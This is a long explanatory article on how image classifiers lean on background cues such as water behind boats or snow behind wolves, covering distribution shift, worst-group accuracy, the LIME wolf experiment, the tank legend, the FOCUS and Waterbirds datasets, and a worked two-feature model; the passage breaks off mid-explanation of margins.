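# How image classifiers fail when the background changes: boats on trailers, wolves without snow, and tests before deployment

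## What distribution shift does to a classifier that uses the background

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "boat", "lorry" or "caravan". Nearly all current ones are neural networks, which compute the label through a long series of simple arithmetic steps that depend on millions of adjustable numbers called weights. People use classifiers to sort photographs, count animals on wildlife cameras and look for disease in X-rays. A well-known weakness is that they often mislabel an object when it appears away from its usual background. Most pictures of boats have water in them, so a classifier trained on thousands of these pictures may come to rely on the water as well as the hull. Water is then a background cue, meaning anything in the image outside the object that the classifier uses to predict the class. In the most famous experiment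 on the subject, the cue is snow behind a wolf.

An image classifier learns what a boat looks like from images that developers have collected and labelled. A training procedure adjusts the network's weights a little at a time to lower the loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the labels. The procedure minimises the average loss over the training images, as the chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* in the textbook Dive into Deep Learning explains. That average doesn't distinguish pixels of hull from pixels of water, and since water is common in boat pictures and easy to detect, the network often ends up relying on it. Bell and Wang (2024) point out in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* that infinitely many functions fit any fixed training set perfectly, and that developers have only limited control over which one they get.

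To check whether a classifier works on new images, developers usually split one pool of images at random, train on one part and measure accuracy on the other (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020, *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*). The second part is called an in-distribution test set because it comes from the same source as the training images. Testing on it shows whether a network has merely memorised its training images, but not whether it relies on a pattern that runs through the whole pool. If 95% of the boats in the pool are afloat, about 95% of the boats in the test set are too, so a classifier that relies on water scores as well there as it did in training.

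Geirhos and colleagues built a toy example of this. They trained a deliberately simple network to tell stars from moons, using images in which every star was at the top right or bottom left and every moon was at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new images with the same arrangement, but when they changed the arrangement, its accuracy fell to the level of random guessing because it had learned location instead of shape. A classifier using shape, location or a count of white pixels (the moons were smaller than the stars) would have passed the in-distribution test, and more images from the same source could not have distinguished between these cues. A convolutional network, the type long standard for images, could not have taken this shortcut. But whatever the network, an in-distribution test cannot reveal reliance on a cue that predicts the label throughout the training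 and test images.

### Distribution shift

Write $X$ for the image and $Y$ for its class. The joint distribution $P(X,Y)$ describes how often each picture occurs together with each label. Distribution shift is a difference between that mix in training and the mix in use:

$$P_{\text{train}}(X,Y) \neq P_{\text{use}}(X,Y)$$

Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) found six other names for the same basic idea in the literature and recommended this definition under the name "dataset shift" in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*. "Distribution shift" and "dataset shift" are both still in use, and Tasche (2026) treats them as synonyms in *Factorizable Joint Shift Revisited*.

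The definition is very broad, so it helps to separate the kinds of change it covers. In label shift, only the frequency of the classes changes. A disease may become more common, for example, while each case of it looks as it always did, so $P(Y)$ changes and $P(X \mid Y)$ stays the same. In covariate shift, the images change but the right answer for any given image does not, so $P(X)$ changes and $P(Y \mid X)$ stays the same. Dive into Deep Learning gives the example of a cat-and-dog classifier that learns from photographs and is then used on cartoons. Tasche describes the two as arguably the most popular assumptions in the field, partly because they are intuitive and partly because they keep the computations manageable.

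When boats are photographed out of the water, they appear in front of tarmac more often. Boats may be exactly as common as before, and tarmac may already be common in the training set, which has many pictures of lorries and caravans.

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations*, isolate this change by giving the background a variable of its own, $Z$:

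$$P(Y,Z,X) = P(Y)\,P(Z \mid Y)\,P(X \mid Z,Y)$$

The factors are, from left to right, how often each class occurs, how often each class appears with each background, and what the picture looks like given an object and a background. In the family of distributions they study, only $P(Z \mid Y)$ differs from one place to another. Their example is a classifier for cows, which usually stand on grassland, and penguins, which are usually near snow. A cow in the snow looks the same in every member of the family, but such cows are more common in some places than in others.

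The older terms for distribution shift do not fit this case neatly. According to *Transfer Learning under Group-Label Shift* (2025), neither the covariate-shift nor the label-shift assumption holds when the make-up of the groups changes in this way. That may be too strong for images with exactly one correct label. A boat on a trailer is a boat both before and after the shift, so $P(Y \mid X)$ has not changed, and the shift is formally a covariate shift. But if the class is taken to be the cause of the image, the same change is a "concept shift" under the definitions of Moreno-Torres and colleagues, because $P(X \mid Y)$ has changed and $P(Y)$ has not. Under either name, $P(Y \mid Z)$ has changed, so water is a weaker sign of a boat than it was, and a classifier that relied on water will do worse.

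### Groups and the accuracy formula

To put numbers on the damage, one divides the images into groups. A group is all images with the same class and the same kind of background: boats on water, boats on trailers, caravans on roads, caravans beside lakes. A rare group is one with few or no training images. Overall accuracy is then a weighted average:

$$\text{overall accuracy} = \sum_{g} (\text{share of group } g) \times (\text{accuracy on group } g)$$

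Accuracy on each group of images is a fixed property of the classifier, but the share of images in each group depends on where the classifier is used. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) sets up the problem in the same way, with training and use as mixtures of the same groups in different proportions.

Take an invented example. A classifier gets 99% of boats on water right and 40% of boats on trailers. In its test set, as in its training set, 95% of the boats are on water, so its accuracy on boats is

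$$0.95 \times 99\% + 0.05 \times 40\% = 96.05\%$$

A motorway operator sees that figure and installs the classifier at a toll, where the charge depends on what a vehicle is carrying. At the toll 90% of the boats are on trailers. (The toll stands beside an estuary, so the remaining tenth are afloat behind the carriageway.) The accuracy on boats is now

$$0.10 \times 99\% + 0.90 \times 40\% = 45.9\%$$

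The model at the toll has the same weights as the one that passed the test, and the same accuracy on boats on water and on boats on trailers. Its accuracy across the two groups combined falls by 5.9 points for every ten percentage points of boats that shift from water to trailers. The shift at the toll is 85 percentage points, so accuracy is about 50 points lower there than in the test.

These figures cover only boats. A full account of the toll would add groups for the other vehicles, for which the background can cause the opposite mistake. For example, the classifier may label a caravan in front of the estuary as a boat.

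Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the group where the classifier does worst. For boats in this example it is 40%, both in the test set and at the toll. A weighted average cannot fall below its smallest value, so 40% is also the lowest accuracy on boats that any mix of the two groups could produce. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) use the same fact in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They want a classifier that does well on any mixture of the groups, and to find the worst mixture they only need to consider the worst group.

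The Waterbirds dataset consists of birds cut out of photographs and pasted onto new backgrounds. In its training set, 95% of waterbirds appear over water and 95% of landbirds over land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images, or 1.2%, show a waterbird on land. A standard network trained on this set classified the training images almost perfectly for every combination of bird and background. On test images, its accuracy was 97.3% on average but 60.0% for the worst combination. When a combination counts for only 1.2% of the average, misclassifying 40% of its images lowers the average by less than half a percentage point.

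Sagawa and colleagues used the formula to calculate the 97.3%. In the test set, they put equal numbers of each kind of bird on land and on water to get enough pictures of the rare combinations. They then weighted each group's accuracy by its share of the training set. The figure would presumably have been lower if they had counted the correct answers in the balanced test set without weighting.

Adding pictures of the rare groups was sensible. Suppose the developer of the toll classifier had held back 200 boats for testing. About ten of them would have been on trailers, and with ten pictures, a true accuracy of 40% could easily be measured as 20% or 60%. In an ordinary test set, a rare group therefore barely affects the average accuracy and has too few pictures for its own accuracy to be measured reliably.

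The formula predicts accuracy at the toll only if boats on trailers look much the same there as they did in the test set. If the toll camera hangs from a gantry and works at night, the 40% may change. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of datasets for studying distribution shift, includes some tasks in which the proportions of familiar kinds of data change and others in which the test data come from kinds absent from training. The second kind of shift can happen with backgrounds too. If the pool contained no boats on trailers, the formula would still hold at the toll, but a test set drawn from that pool could not be used to estimate accuracy on them.

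Worst-group accuracy also depends on someone having listed the right groups, and it can mislead when used alone. A classifier that labelled nearly everything "boat" would do very well on boats on trailers, but it would have poor precision, the share of images labelled "boat" that really are boats. Yang and colleagues trained over 10,000 models on 12 datasets and found a trade-off between worst-group accuracy and precision on the worst class. They recommend choosing test metrics with that trade-off in mind.

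### When a background cue does harm

The link between water and boats is a spurious correlation, which here means a link between a cue and a class that holds in the training images but may not hold in use. In statistics, the phrase means a correlation in which neither thing causes the other. Bell and Wang examined 287 machine-learning papers to see what researchers mean by it. The most common meaning, found in 126 papers (44%), was a correlation that fails to carry over to new data. In 104 papers, it meant a cue that is irrelevant to the task (a paper could count under several headings). Only 12 used the phrase in a causal sense.

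A background cue is harmless until its link to the class changes, because a correlation can be spurious in the statistical sense and still be a sound basis for prediction. Bell and Wang give the example of tides and moonlight. The phase of the moon governs both, so a forecaster might predict tides fairly well from the brightness of the night, although neither causes the other. Similarly, the toll's classifier could work well in a harbour where 95% of boats are afloat, and on a foggy day the water might even help it recognise them. *Spawrious* (2023), a benchmark of images with controlled backgrounds, explains that spurious features are not always harmful and points out that people use context too.

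The harm depends on how heavily the classifier relies on the background and how much the link between background and class changes. In an experiment in *Beyond Distribution Shift* (2023), a network learned from images in which cows mostly stood on grass and birds mostly appeared on water, with a correlation strength of 0.9. It classified 97.2% of the training images correctly. On test images with the link reversed, so that the cows were on water and the birds on grass, its accuracy was 59.9%, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing between two classes. Some of that drop may be the ordinary loss between training images and new ones, since the comparison doesn't include an in-distribution test score.

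Accuracy can fall further than that. Puli and colleagues prove, for a simple mathematical example, that when the link reverses, a predictor that was the best possible in training can do worse than one that ignores its input and uses only the class frequencies. A reversed link does more harm than an uninformative background because it pushes the predictor towards the wrong answer instead of only removing a clue.

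Whether a correlation is "spurious" therefore depends on the distribution. Bell and Wang complain that researchers who ask for correlations that generalise rarely say to which data, and they observe that no correlation would hold in every possible distribution. Water is a good cue for boats at the harbour but a bad one at the toll, and the harbour pictures alone give no sign of this. Puli and colleagues note that the link is fixed within any single distribution. Discovering that it can change therefore requires images from a second source, or somebody who knows that boats also travel by road.

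## The two standard examples, wolves on snow and boats on water

Explanations of background cues tend to use one of two examples, a classifier that mistakes a husky on snow for a wolf or one that fails to recognise a boat on a trailer. The husky example comes from a published experiment in which researchers deliberately built a faulty classifier. The boat example is only an illustration, and no published experiment appears to have tested classifiers on boats on trailers. Researchers have, however, examined what classifiers use to recognise boats and tested classifiers on ships in unusual places.

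### Wolves on snow

In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME, a method that explains a prediction by greying out patches of the image and recording how the output changes. To test whether such explanations help people notice that a classifier has learned the wrong thing, they deliberately trained a flawed one.

"Why Should I Trust You?" describes a classifier trained to tell wolves from huskies on 20 images, hand-picked so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. Because the training set had no wolves without snow and no huskies on snow, a rule based only on snow fit the images as well as a rule based on the animal.

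Ribeiro and colleagues ran each picture through the early part of Inception, a network that Google had already trained, and took the numbers from its first max-pooling layer. The only part they trained was a logistic regression, which multiplies each of these numbers by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability. Early layers of image networks mostly respond to edges, colours and small textures, which make a pale, even area at the bottom of a picture much easier to detect than the shape of a muzzle. Using this layer probably made the classifier more likely to rely on snow, although the paper gives no reason for the choice.

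On 60 further images, the classifier predicted "wolf" when there was snow or a light area at the bottom and "husky" otherwise, whatever the animal's colour, position or pose. The paper does not report accuracy separately for wolves and huskies with and without snow. If the classifier followed this pattern on every image, its accuracy was 100% on wolves with snow and huskies without it, and 0% on the rest.

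The experiment involved 27 graduate students who had each taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten predictions without explanations. Eight were correct, and the two mistakes were a wolf without snow and a husky on snow. Ribeiro and colleagues asked the students whether they trusted the algorithm to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. The students then saw the same ten pictures with LIME's explanations and answered the questions again. Three evaluators read the answers independently and decided by majority whether each student had mentioned the snow or the background.

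| | Before the explanations | After the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Students who trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Students who named snow or the background as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

In the "before" column, 15 of the 27 students did not mention a snow rule, even though it accounts for all ten predictions, including both mistakes. The 12 who did mention it also guessed at other patterns. The selection of pictures made the rule fairly easy to spot. If 95% of the animals in a collection appear on their usual background, ten pictures drawn at random would contain no exception about 60% of the time ($0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$), so a reviewer would often see ten correct answers and no mistake to investigate.

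The table can't show how much of the change came from the explanations, because no comparison group looked at the ten pictures twice without them. Some students may have noticed the snow on a second look, or taken the repeated question as a hint that they had missed something. Ribeiro and colleagues also call the sample small. Still, a second look alone seems unlikely to explain a rise from 12 to 25 out of 27 students.

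The experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training produces such a classifier. The researchers state that they "trained this bad classifier intentionally", and the tiny training set, the perfect link between snow and wolves, and the use of an early layer are all unusual.

The same paper also reports a failure that nobody set up deliberately, in a classifier of text rather than images. The classifier was trained to tell posts about Christianity from posts about atheism in the 20 newsgroups collection, a standard set of posts from internet discussion groups. It got 94.0% of the held-out posts right, but LIME showed that it was relying partly on words such as "Posting", which has nothing to do with either subject. The word appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. Ribeiro and colleagues then collected 819 web pages on each subject, and on these the classifier's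 accuracy was 57.3%, where guessing would give 50%. After they removed many such words and retrained the classifier, its accuracy fell to 88.6% on the held-out posts but rose to 69.0% on the web pages.

Since 69.0% is still far below 88.6%, the removed words can't account for the whole drop. Web pages differ from newsgroup posts in many other ways. But anyone choosing between the two classifiers by held-out accuracy would have picked the one that did worse on the web pages. According to the paper, many researchers had unwittingly published classifiers for this task that would not generalise. The newsgroup example is therefore much better evidence than the wolves that the problem arises by accident.

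### Retellings and the tank story

Some retellings of the wolf experiment leave out that the fault was deliberate. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an essay that traces a similar, older story, quotes a 2017 article by Evgeniy Nikolaychuk about a neural network that learned to tell dogs from wolves by looking at grass and snow. He says the network "learned incorrectly" and, in the quoted passage, doesn't mention that researchers chose the pictures to get that result. The grass is also an addition, since in the original paper the husky pictures only had to have no snow.

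In the training photographs, the wolves were on snow and the huskies were not. It is easy to reverse the two, because huskies are sled dogs and the photograph in the paper shows a husky on snow. That photograph is one of the classifier's two mistakes among the ten test predictions. The classifier called this husky a wolf because of the snow behind it.

The wolf experiment was set up deliberately and is well documented. People tell the tank story as an accident, but nobody has produced documents to support it. In a common version, the US military wants to find camouflaged tanks. Researchers take 100 photographs of tanks hidden among trees and 100 of trees alone, train a neural network on half of them and keep the rest for testing. The network gets every test photograph right, but when the Pentagon tries it on new photographs, it does no better than guessing. Eventually somebody notices that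 all the tanks had been photographed on a cloudy day and all the empty scenes on a sunny one, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

This version of the parable is quite precise, because the photographs kept for testing are an in-distribution test set. Other versions are less careful. The essay points out that in some of them the network fails on its held-out pictures, which would suggest a different fault, that the network had memorised its training set.

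The details vary between tellings. In some, the tanks were there on the sunny day. In one, the photographer shot the tanks in the morning and the empty range after lunch, and in another, somebody had developed two rolls of film differently. The date ranges from the 1960s to the Gulf War of 1991. The essay's writer and several other people searched for an original report for more than five years and found only sources that cite one another. The earliest printed version in the essay's collection is a 1992 article by Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, who call the story a "legend". Hubert Dreyfus repeated it almost word for word in a book the same year but didn't call it a legend. Retellings of the wolf experiment dropped the word "intentionally" in much the same way.

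Laveen Kanal worked on a project at Philco-Ford in 1962 and 1963 to recognise tanks in aerial photographs. He wrote in 1991 that the method worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports. Edward Fredkin, a computer scientist, recalled in a 2013 email that he had heard a talk about half a century earlier on a network that detected tanks. He said he had pointed out that the picture with tanks was obviously taken on a sunny day and the one without on a cloudy day, so the network might have learned only to tell a bright picture from a dim one.

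The essay suggests that Fredkin was commenting on Kanal's project, and that his objection turned into a finding as people repeated it. This is plausible, but it's a guess. Fredkin never claimed that anyone had confirmed his suspicion, and the essay takes this as a sign that nobody did. If the talk was about Kanal's project, the suspicion may well have been wrong, because a report from that project describes a step that removes the overall brightness of an image before classification.

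The essay also argues that a modern network would be unlikely to rely on brightness to detect tanks. Developers now usually standardise the brightness of their images, and they often brighten, darken, crop or flip them at random during training. Large training sets combine pictures from many photographers and cameras, so the quirks of a single shoot matter less. These are good reasons to doubt that a modern tank detector would fail in this particular way, but they apply much less well to snow or water. A brighter or mirrored picture of a boat still has water in it, and combining pictures from many photographers won't help much if almost all of them photograph boats on water.

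The essay also includes Thomas Dietterich's firsthand account of a mistake in his own project on recognising insects, something nobody has provided for the tank story. Dietterich's team stored specimens from 54 classes in boxes sorted by class. Student workers photographed the specimens in alcohol, one box at a time, and the alcohol formed different bubbles on different days. The classifier did surprisingly well, but a heatmap, which marks the parts of an image that an explanation method credits for a prediction, showed that it was relying on the bubbles and ignoring the insects. Dietterich gives no accuracy figures.

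### Boats on water

The best evidence that a classifier has recognised boats by the water comes from PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of photographs with 20 labelled classes of object. In *Analyzing Classifiers*, Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015) used these photographs to compare a deep neural network with a classifier based on Fisher vectors, an older technique that describes an image by the statistics of its small patches.

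The Fisher vector classifier measures the texture of thousands of overlapping patches and compares each patch with a stock of typical ones. It then averages the results and passes them to a simple linear classifier. According to *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019), which analyses the same pair of classifiers, it averages over the whole image and also over seven smaller regions. The classifier can therefore give weight to the lower part of the picture. It works from a grey-scale copy of the image, so it could recognise water only by texture and brightness.

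The Fisher vector classifier had an average precision of 70.88% on the boat class, and the deep network had 77.20%. Average precision measures how well a classifier ranks pictures that contain a boat above pictures that don't. The gap was much wider for sheep, where the deep network led by almost 25 points. Judging by the scores alone, the two classifiers had learned about equally good ways to recognise boats.

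Bach and colleagues then made heatmaps with a method called layer-wise relevance propagation. It starts from the classifier's score for "boat" and works backwards through the computation, dividing the score at each step among the inputs that contributed to it. Each pixel ends up with a share, called its relevance, and in the basic version of the method the shares add up to the score. In two typical boat pictures, most of the relevance fell on the water below the boat for the Fisher vector classifier and on the boat itself for the deep network. Averaged over many boat pictures, the relevance was concentrated at the bottom of the image for the Fisher vector classifier and in the middle for the deep network.

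The photographs in PASCAL VOC come with a box drawn around each object, so the team could also put a number on the use of background:

$$\mu = \frac{\text{average relevance per pixel outside the box}}{\text{average relevance per pixel inside the box}}$$

A high ratio means that the classifier takes much of its evidence from outside the object. The Fisher vector classifier's ratio was particularly high for boats and aeroplanes, which the researchers attributed to the water and sky around them. It was low for cars, bicycles and motorbikes. All three appear in streets, so a street cannot help a classifier tell them apart, whereas hardly any of the 20 classes except boats appear on water. How useful a background is as a cue therefore depends on the other classes. The ratio is a rough measure because the boxes are rectangular, so any water inside a boat's box counts as part of the boat.

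From these heatmaps, Bach and colleagues concluded that the Fisher vector classifier's performance would probably fall drastically on boats outside the water, and that the deep network's would fall less. They did not test this prediction on pictures of boats on land, so the size of the drop remains unknown. They did check the heatmaps by adding noise to image regions in order of relevance. The classifier's score dropped faster than when they added noise to regions in random order, so the heatmaps do pick out regions that affect the classifier's score.

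*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors* contains a single test of this kind, on a picture of a shipwreck on land. The paper warns that a classifier might reject a ship in a dry dock because nearly all the ships in its training images were afloat. In the test, the Fisher vector classifier found strong evidence against "boat" and predicted "aeroplane", while the deep network still found evidence for "boat" in the outline of the wreck. The result fits the earlier prediction, but it comes from only one picture, and a wreck may be hard to recognise for reasons unrelated to the missing water.

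The data don't quite support the broad conclusion Bach and colleagues drew from the comparison, that deep networks base their decisions on the object and ignore its context. The two classifiers differed in training data as well as depth. The deep network learned from a large collection of other photographs before it was trained on PASCAL VOC, while the Fisher vector classifier learned only from the PASCAL VOC training images. Boats are also not among the seven classes for which the deep network used the least context.

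Later evidence on deep networks also points the other way. In Salient ImageNet, people described what individual features respond to inside a network trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Five people described a feature connected with the class "catamaran", a boat with two hulls, and all five marked its main focus as the background. Four named the water or the sea, and the fifth wrote only that the images focus on the background. All five descriptions of a feature connected with "yawl", a kind of sailing boat, name water, though one annotator filed it under "separate object" instead of "background".

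So at least one deep network contained features for boat classes that people recognised as water detectors. The descriptions don't show how much these features contribute to the final label. A network with features for both water and sails can still recognise a catamaran on a beach by its sails. A water feature can help separate boats from the hundreds of classes that appear on land, but it can't help tell a catamaran from a yawl, since both are usually afloat.

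### Ships in uncommon settings

Measuring what happens to accuracy requires pictures of familiar objects in unfamiliar places. For *FOCUS*, Kattakinda and Feizi (2022) collected about 21,000 such pictures across ten classes: truck, car, plane, ship, cat, dog, horse, deer, frog and bird. They used search engine queries that paired each class with a setting, such as "on grass", "in fog" or "at night", and added a few special queries like "ship on ice" and "ship on a dock".

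The searches returned about 37,000 images, but many did not match the query. Kattakinda and Feizi paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to check the images and record each one's time of day, weather and location. An image can have several locations, so a ship moored beside a road may be labeled both "water" and "street".

The researchers then marked some settings as uncommon for each class, mainly those with few pictures, though they admit that this choice is subjective. They also marked "plane on water" as uncommon, because the two aeroplane classes in ImageNet are airliners and warplanes, neither of which is usually found on water.

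They tested eight well-known classifiers without any further training. Seven were trained on ImageNet. The eighth, CLIP, was trained on 400 million captioned pictures and labels an image by comparing it with short written descriptions. For all eight, accuracy fell as the number of uncommon attributes rose from none to one to two. The researchers left out pictures with three uncommon attributes because there were at most a few dozen. The gap in accuracy between pictures with no uncommon attributes and pictures with at least one ranged from 21.6 percentage points for CLIP to 29.8 for ResNet, a widely used convolutional network.

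They also calculated the gap for each attribute separately:

$$G_a = \text{accuracy where } a \text{ is common} - \text{accuracy where } a \text{ is uncommon}$$

| Attribute | Smallest gap among the eight classifiers | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|
| Time of day | 0 points | 12 points |
| Weather | 17 points | 23 points |
| Location | 15 points | 20 points |

Location is the most important attribute for background cues. Fog and snowfall hide the object as well as changing the background, so a classifier that ignored the background would still show part of the weather gap.

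Some of the location gap has other causes. In natural photographs, an object in an unusual place often looks unusual too. A plane on water, for example, is probably a seaplane, which has floats that airliners lack. The scoring also contributes to the gap. The ImageNet classifiers choose among 1,000 labels, and Kattakinda and Feizi counted an answer as correct only if it belonged to the right one of their ten classes. In one of their examples, a ResNet relied on the water in a picture and answered "seashore". That was wrong because the object was out at sea, but the answer would have counted as an error even if the picture had included a beach and "seashore" had been a fair description. The 15 to 20 points are therefore better read as the total drop in accuracy from an unusual location than as the share of accuracy that comes from background cues.

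Kattakinda and Feizi also retrained the last layer of each classifier except CLIP on 70% of the pictures and tested on the rest. All seven improved on uncommon settings. A model called ViT-B/16 gained the most, 40 points on pictures with one uncommon attribute and 56 points on pictures with two. Because the earlier layers were unchanged, they must already have been computing much of what the network needed to recognise these objects, and the old last layer was not using it well. Part of the gain may also have come from training only on pictures of the ten classes, which discourages answers outside those classes, such as "seashore".

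All these results combine the ten classes, and only about one picture in twelve shows a ship. Of the 1,761 ship pictures, 1,606 (91%) contain water, which is more than the dataset's purpose might suggest. Grass is recorded in 105 and street in 103, but a picture can be included in several of these counts.

At most 104 of FOCUS's ship pictures show a ship at a listed location with no water in view. The published counts give 1,606 ship pictures that include water and 155 others. For 51 of those 155, the workers chose no location, either because they couldn't tell or because none of the listed places was visible. Since 187 ship pictures include sand, at least 83 of them must also include water. A classifier that relied heavily on water could therefore do quite well on many of FOCUS's ships in uncommon locations, and a test for the motorway toll would need to start from the 104 without water.

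One published mistake does look rather like the toll's problem. In *Interpretable Failure Detection with Human-Level Concepts*, Nguyen, Li and Peng (2025) show a picture of a ship, with a road also visible, that CLIP labels an automobile with high confidence. The picture comes from CIFAR-10, a collection of very small images in ten classes. To see why CLIP made the mistake, they compared the picture with short phrases that describe each class. The picture matched "road vehicle" and "four wheels", which describe automobiles, and "cargo area" and "trailer", which describe trucks. The word "trailer" was on the list because trucks have trailers, and the researchers mention only the road, so the match doesn't establish that the ship is on a trailer.

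Nguyen and colleagues blame the road for the error, and they may be right, but they did not test CLIP on the same image with the road removed. In an image this small, the hull itself might look like a vehicle. Resemblance did contribute to the error in their other example, where CLIP mistook a sailing boat on open water for an aeroplane, partly because of the boat's shape and partly because the water looked like sky.

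## Why training makes a classifier use the background

A classifier that uses the water in boat pictures often gets more of its training images right than one that uses only the boat. A two-feature model shows this and is simple enough to work out by hand.

### The best use of two features

Let the label $y$ be $+1$ for a boat and $-1$ for a caravan, with the two classes equally common. The classifier receives only two numbers for each image. The object feature, $x_o$, measures how much the vehicle looks like a boat, and the background feature, $x_b$, measures how much the surroundings look like water. In the training images, each number equals the label plus random noise:

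$$x_o = y + \varepsilon_o, \quad \varepsilon_o \sim N(0, 1) \qquad\qquad x_b = y + \varepsilon_b, \quad \varepsilon_b \sim N(0, \tfrac{1}{4})$$

The two noise terms are independent. The background term has the smaller variance because water is usually easier to detect than a hull. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) studies a model of the same form with different numbers.

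A feature with mean $y$ and variance $\sigma^2$ contributes $2x/\sigma^2$ to the log-odds of "boat" against "caravan", so a less noisy feature counts for more. Because the noise terms are independent, the two contributions simply add up:

$$\ln \frac{P(\text{boat} \mid x_o, x_b)}{P(\text{caravan} \mid x_o, x_b)} = \frac{2x_o}{1} + \frac{2x_b}{1/4} = 2\,(x_o + 4x_b)$$

For images of this kind, the most accurate rule, linear or not, is therefore to answer "boat" whenever $x_o + 4x_b$ is positive. This rule gives the background four times as much weight as the object.

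For a boat in the training images, the score $x_o + 4x_b$ has a mean of $1 + 4 = 5$ and a variance of $1 + 16 \times \tfrac{1}{4} = 5$. The accuracy is $\Phi(5/\sqrt{5}) = 98.7\%$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution below $z$. If boats and caravans swap backgrounds, the mean falls to $1 - 4 = -3$ and the accuracy falls to $\Phi(-3/\sqrt{5}) = 9.0\%$.

| Background in use | Weights 1 and 4 | Object feature only |
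|---|---|---|
| Linked to the class as in training | 98.7% | 84.1% |
| Neutral, so that $x_b$ averages 0 | 67.3% | 84.1% |
| Water or tarmac, equally often for both classes | 53.9% | 84.1% |
| Link reversed | 9.0% | 84.1% |

In both middle rows, the background carries no information about the class, but the accuracies differ. A neutral background, such as a grey studio wall, only adds noise. When half the boats are on tarmac, the background misleads the classifier on that half, and the accuracy is the average of 98.7% and 9.0%.

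Using the background is the correct solution to the training problem, because a classifier that used only the object feature would be 14.6 points less accurate on the training images. Ignoring the background would protect the classifier if backgrounds later changed, but nothing in the training images indicates that they will.

A few boats on trailers in the training set would not change this. Suppose the background is always unmistakable, and 95% of boats are on water and 95% of caravans on tarmac. Tarmac then lowers the log-odds of "boat" by $\ln(0.95/0.05) \approx 2.94$, while the object feature still contributes $2x_o$. The best rule gets a boat on tarmac right only if $x_o$ exceeds 1.47, which happens 32% of the time. Its overall accuracy is 96.0%, compared with 84.1% for a rule that uses only the object. More images in the same proportions wouldn't help, because this is already the best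 rule for that mix.

The argument depends on the object feature being noisy. If its variance were 1/16 instead of 1, the best weights in the first version of the model would be 16 for the object and 4 for the background, and the classifier would still get 99.6% of images right with the link reversed. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur point out in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2020) that classifiers also rely on backgrounds in tasks where the object's shape determines the label. The derivation can't explain those cases, so something about the way networks learn must add to the effect.

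### What Waterbirds rewards

The Waterbirds dataset makes it possible to compare the two cues on real images. Sagawa and colleagues, who introduced it in their 2019 paper, counted seabirds and waterfowl such as albatrosses and mallards as waterbirds, and all other species as landbirds. The backgrounds show oceans, lakes and forests. The 4,795 training images divide as follows:

| | Land background | Water background |
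|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) lists the same four numbers but appears to swap the two classes. In its order, the 56 images would be landbirds on water, whereas the 2019 paper describes its smallest group as waterbirds on land.

A rule that uses only the background, labeling water images "waterbird" and land images "landbird", gets $3{,}498 + 1{,}057 = 4{,}555$ images right, or 95.0%. Its accuracy is 100% on the two groups where the background matches the bird and 0% on the other two. Labeling every image "landbird" would score 76.8%.

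A rule based only on the bird would have to make fewer than 240 mistakes to do better. That is possible but not easy. Some of the labels are wrong, as Hill, LaBonte and colleagues note in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025), and a photograph doesn't always show a bird's feet or bill clearly. When Kirichenko and colleagues trained and tested a network on the same birds against a plain grey background, its accuracy on the harder class was 95.5%. So the bird predicts the label only slightly better than the background does, and a network can score higher by using both.

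### Features that are easy to learn

One cue can be easier to learn than another even when their scores are similar. Each training step changes the weights in the direction that reduces the loss fastest, so the network tends to learn first the cues that require only small weight changes. Once such a cue has lowered the loss, the remaining images do less to make the network learn other cues.

A result in the 2019 Waterbirds paper fits this account. After one pass through the training images, an ordinary network had an average test accuracy of 93.8% but only 6.7% on the worst group, close to the 95% and 0% of the background-only rule. After the full 300 passes, its worst-group accuracy had risen to 60.0%. The network seems to have learned the background almost at once and the birds later. But landbirds outnumber waterbirds by more than three to one, so an early bias towards answering "landbird"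 probably also lowered the first worst-group figure.

Researchers call this tendency simplicity bias. Kirichenko and colleagues studied it by extending a 2020 experiment by Shah and colleagues, in which each image has two halves. The top half shows a handwritten 0 or 1, which is very easy to classify. The bottom half shows something harder to classify, such as a small photograph of a car or truck in the hardest version. The bottom half always matches the label.

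When the top half also matched the label in every training image, the networks used it alone. Their worst-group accuracy was 0% on test images with mismatched halves, although the bottom half had predicted the label just as well during training. When the top half matched in only 99% or 95% of the training images, the networks learned the bottom half well and could use it when the researchers blacked out the digit in the top half. A few exceptions in training can therefore greatly change what a network learns, even if they don't stop it from using the easy cue.

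### Geometric and statistical skews

Simplicity bias does not explain every case. Nagarajan and colleagues constructed tasks in which the object feature predicts the label perfectly and a straight boundary separates the classes, while the background predicts the label correctly only most of the time. Trained classifiers still use the background, even though the object feature is neither noisy nor complex. The paper traces this to two properties of the training images.

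The first concerns the margin, which is the distance between a classifier's boundary and the nearest training example. When a linear classifier can separate the training data, standard training eventually approaches the boundary with the largest margin. That boundary is given by the smallest weights that score every training example at least 1 on the correct side.

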